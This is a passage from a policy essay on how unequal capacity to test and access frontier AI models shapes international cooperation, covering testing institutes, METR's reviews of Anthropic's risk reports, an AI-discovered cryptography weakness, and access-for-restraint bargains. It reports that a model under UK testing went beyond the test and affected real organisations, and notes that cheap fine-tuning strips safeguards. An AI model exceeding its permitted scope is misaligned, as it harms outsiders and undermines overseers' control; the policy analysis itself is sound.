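As an example with invented numbers, suppose a state is deciding whether to join such a restriction. Joining would do it a tenth as much harm as the attacks it would prevent, so the state joins if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the danger is real. Its initial estimate is 5%.

Then a rival state warns of the danger. The rival would always warn of a real danger, but because it gains when others hold back, it would also warn half the time when there was none. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 50, and the rival would warn in all 50 and in 475 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 50 of its 525 warnings would be true, so a warning raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 9.5%, and the state that hears it stays out.

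Now suppose the state can run its own test, which never misses a real danger and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. It would sound an alarm in all 50 dangerous situations and in 95 harmless ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance of danger to about 34%, and the state joins.

The rival's warning is almost enough to justify joining, and it would be enough if the rival gave false warnings in 47% of harmless cases instead of 50%. But the state has to guess that rate, and it will probably guess high for a rival. The state's own test also keeps it from joining needlessly, because the test would find no danger in 855 of the 950 harmless situations. A state that can test will therefore refuse some restrictions that a more trusting state would accept.

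### Who can test frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute can test versions of models that ordinary customers never get. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. Such testing is risky. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. A new institute in a small country would need to know how to contain a model as well as how to test it, and a company could reasonably hesitate to give it a model without those safeguards.

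In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the intelligence services both examine AI models. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it or say what the tests measure (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Other governments therefore can't tell what it means for a model to pass the American tests.

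These institutes belong to an international network that Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is in Latin America or South Asia. China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, isn't a member either. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on how to evaluate models. The guidance helps a new institute with its methods, but it doesn't oblige any company to give the institute a model.

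The European Commission depends less on companies' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand access to a model through an API or to its source code. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have no power over unreleased models, even though testing them would give the earliest warning. Malawi benefits from the law only if the Commission shares what it finds or a company changes its model everywhere.

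### What METR could and couldn't check

METR, an American research group that evaluates AI models, provides some of the closest outside scrutiny of AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part.

In August 2026 Anthropic concluded in a report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were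 not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that read only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was. Anthropic could also have blocked the review, although it removed nothing from it.

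More access solved only part of the problem. For a second study, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. A ministry in Brasília can read METR's conclusion but can't check the reasoning behind it. The ministry has to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic because METR doesn't sell the models.

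The benefit of having outside evaluators work inside AI companies depends on the terms. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on companies to admit such evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, which means a company could not veto a review. They also want companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and views. Companies could include one that governments in Africa or Latin America trust.

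Governments have started to ask for similar checks. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and access for every region to trusted evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also want UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. METR's experience suggests that it would be hard to establish when a threshold has been crossed. If specialists with private data can say only that one company's models plausibly crossed the company's own threshold, governments with less data could argue for months about whether to meet.

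### The cryptography warning

A recent case shows how an early warning spreads. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

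AI companies' private talks with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI began in the summer, according to an Axios report summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the government asked them to pause the work. On 2 December three US agencies told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

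Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that it was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The European Commission said it shared the Americans' concern, and German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines for new encryption, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026).

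Governments outside this circle could still protect themselves to some extent by switching to post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the American standards for it. Those standards are public, so Malawi's central bank can use them without anyone's permission. Whitehouse said people with reputable online services and devices that update themselves will get the new encryption automatically. He expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals.

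But a vague warning takes more work to act on than a specific one. Suppose the central bank has 40 systems and only six use a weak algorithm. If it knew which algorithm, it could replace those six first. Otherwise it has to work through all 40 or guess. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA did tell operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use. But the agency wrote this mainly for America's most sensitive networks, and its list may include methods that the companies didn't find to be weak. The central bank also can't tell which of its old messages are at risk from someone who recorded them years ago and could decrypt them later.

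The warning also came from an agency with a reason to keep other countries' encryption weak. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had planted a flaw in an American standard for generating random numbers, and the United States withdrew the standard the next year. Other governments might therefore discount the NSA's advice, as the state in the example discounts its rival's. This warning is more credible because Britain confirmed it, though Britain had learned of the discovery from the Americans. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which costs them money and makes the warning more credible. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials still dislike having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the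 security of their systems.

There are good reasons to keep the methods secret. Some of the 193 UN members employ hackers, so a description that reached all of them would soon reach attackers. Naming an algorithm is less dangerous than explaining how to break it, though attackers could still use the name to work out where to look. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the US government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government publicly instead of the NSA. Foreign governments would probably find NIST easier to believe. Trusted cryptographers from several regions could also see the evidence in confidence and tell their governments which systems to replace first.

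### Who could repair their software

Access to Mythos raised a similar problem in April. Anthropic at first gave access to only about 50 organisations. The model found weaknesses that experts had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access. In May a minister told Singapore's parliament that the government had no direct access, and warned the country not to assume it would always get new models early, ORF Middle East reports. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting and told banks to share information about threats as they appeared.

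Meetings of this kind help banks respond to an attack, but they don't find the flaws in a bank's own software. Outsiders benefit when a member of the group repairs a widely used program. But a published repair also shows attackers where the old flaw was, so a hospital in Dhaka is in more danger than before until it installs the update. An AI model that can write an attack from the repair shortens the time the hospital has to do this. Offices with few technicians tend to update late, so repairs that help most users may temporarily leave these offices more exposed.

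Switzerland's financial regulator had the opposite worry from Germany's central bank, warning that uncontrolled, broad availability of models like Mythos would be a "systemic risk". The two positions are compatible, because a company can give a model early to defenders in many countries while keeping it off general sale. Defenders then have time to repair their systems before attackers get an equally good model, though that time may be short. GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack on a company network within weeks of Mythos. Open-weight models have recently trailed in cybersecurity by six to seven months, so one might match the April version of Mythos around the end of 2026, or later if Mythos was an unusually large step.

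### Trading access for restraint

Those who control access to frontier models can ask countries that want it for something in return. In his 2024 article "Chips for Peace", the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules, using the members' control of advanced chips. Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed a tougher version in 2023. An international body would certify countries that enforced its safety standards, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods made with those countries' AI.

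The model for such bargains is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country joined, and only nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. American protection of countries such as Germany and Japan also helped keep the number low.

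AI would be harder to inspect than uranium. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs typically need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. No such measurement separates a safe model from a dangerous one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Uranium is also heavy, scarce and hard to hide, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. Large data centres are easier to find, so an agreement could cover the chips used to train frontier models, but people also use those chips to forecast floods and run ordinary businesses.

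AI should be easier to share than nuclear technology in one respect, because a company can offer a hosted model without giving away the weights and can watch for misuse. Nuclear suppliers had less control. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But control over a hosted model also weakens the bargain, because the supplier can withdraw access at once. The June shutdown showed how quickly a country that gave up its own programme for hosted access could be left with neither.

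In another invented example, access to the best models is worth 10 to a country each year, and its own weaker alternative is worth 6. If the country gives up the alternative in exchange for access and then loses access, it has nothing. The trade is worthwhile only if the country puts the chance of keeping access above 60%. If open-weight models improve until the alternative is worth 9, that chance has to be above 90%. Offering access therefore secures the least restraint when the best models are worth little more than the alternatives, which is also when most countries can get a capable model somewhere else.

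Poor countries can't credibly offer to give up frontier models that they could never afford to build. But any government can offer to report incidents or enforce rules on the servers in its territory, and Malaysia and Brazil host data centres that foreign developers can rent. The larger problem is who can promise them access in return. The US government can stop a company from serving Kenya, but would find it harder to make one serve Kenya at a loss for 20 years. A bargain would need contracts, prepaid computing power or a copy of an older model that the country could keep if the service stopped.

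### When agreement among a few is enough

Unequal capacity may matter little for cooperation on the most dangerous models. The United States and China have so much of the world's computing power that if they agreed on a limit, nobody else could train a comparable model soon. Two governments can also bargain more quickly than 193, and each could build the capacity to check the other. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1987, when they agreed to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles under mutual inspection. The treaty did not depend on other countries' ability to verify it.

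Wider access also brings dangers, especially through open weights, because the developer can neither monitor their use nor recall them. A model's built-in safeguards are also fragile. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, could break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer safeguards may be harder to remove, but anyone with the weights can keep trying. Countries need models that nobody else can switch off, and this conflicts with everyone's interest in being able to stop a dangerous one.

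There is a strong case for a small group of governments agreeing to limit training. That case weakens over time after a model's release, because more developers can match it, including those that publish their weights. An agreement between two governments might control the first dangerous model, but controlling the twentieth would require many more governments. Even a small group would have to include China, since a purely American agreement would not cover the best open-weight models.

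Exclusion can also increase the number of developers. In 1946 the United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped it build the atomic bomb. Britain built its own, tested it in 1952 and regained American cooperation in 1958. According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, after the events of June some governments want to build their own AI models, alone or together, and others are looking for leverage in the supply chain. Britain had unusual expertise, and few countries can afford the roughly $14 billion that a leading AI system costs, so exclusion would probably create a handful of new frontier developers at most. But even two or three more would make an agreement harder to reach and to check.

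Most excluded countries would more likely turn to open-weight models. Their users would then move from services that companies can monitor to models that nobody monitors, the outcome that worries opponents of wider access. These countries would also still have to trust foreign developers, because a downloaded model can contain hidden flaws that its developer planted or never noticed.

The risks of misuse justify holding back the weights of the most capable models, and sometimes the models themselves. They are a much weaker reason to refuse foreign governments a monitored service, test results or an early warning, which give away far less. Kenya's institute could, for example, use a secure facility to test models for its neighbours in languages that companies rarely check. In the example at the start, suppose the undecided state can't run a test itself but trusts the Kenyan institute's. Suppose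 also that this test catches every real danger and gives false alarms in 20% of harmless cases. An alarm would then raise the state's estimate of the chance of danger from 5% to about 21%, and the state would join.
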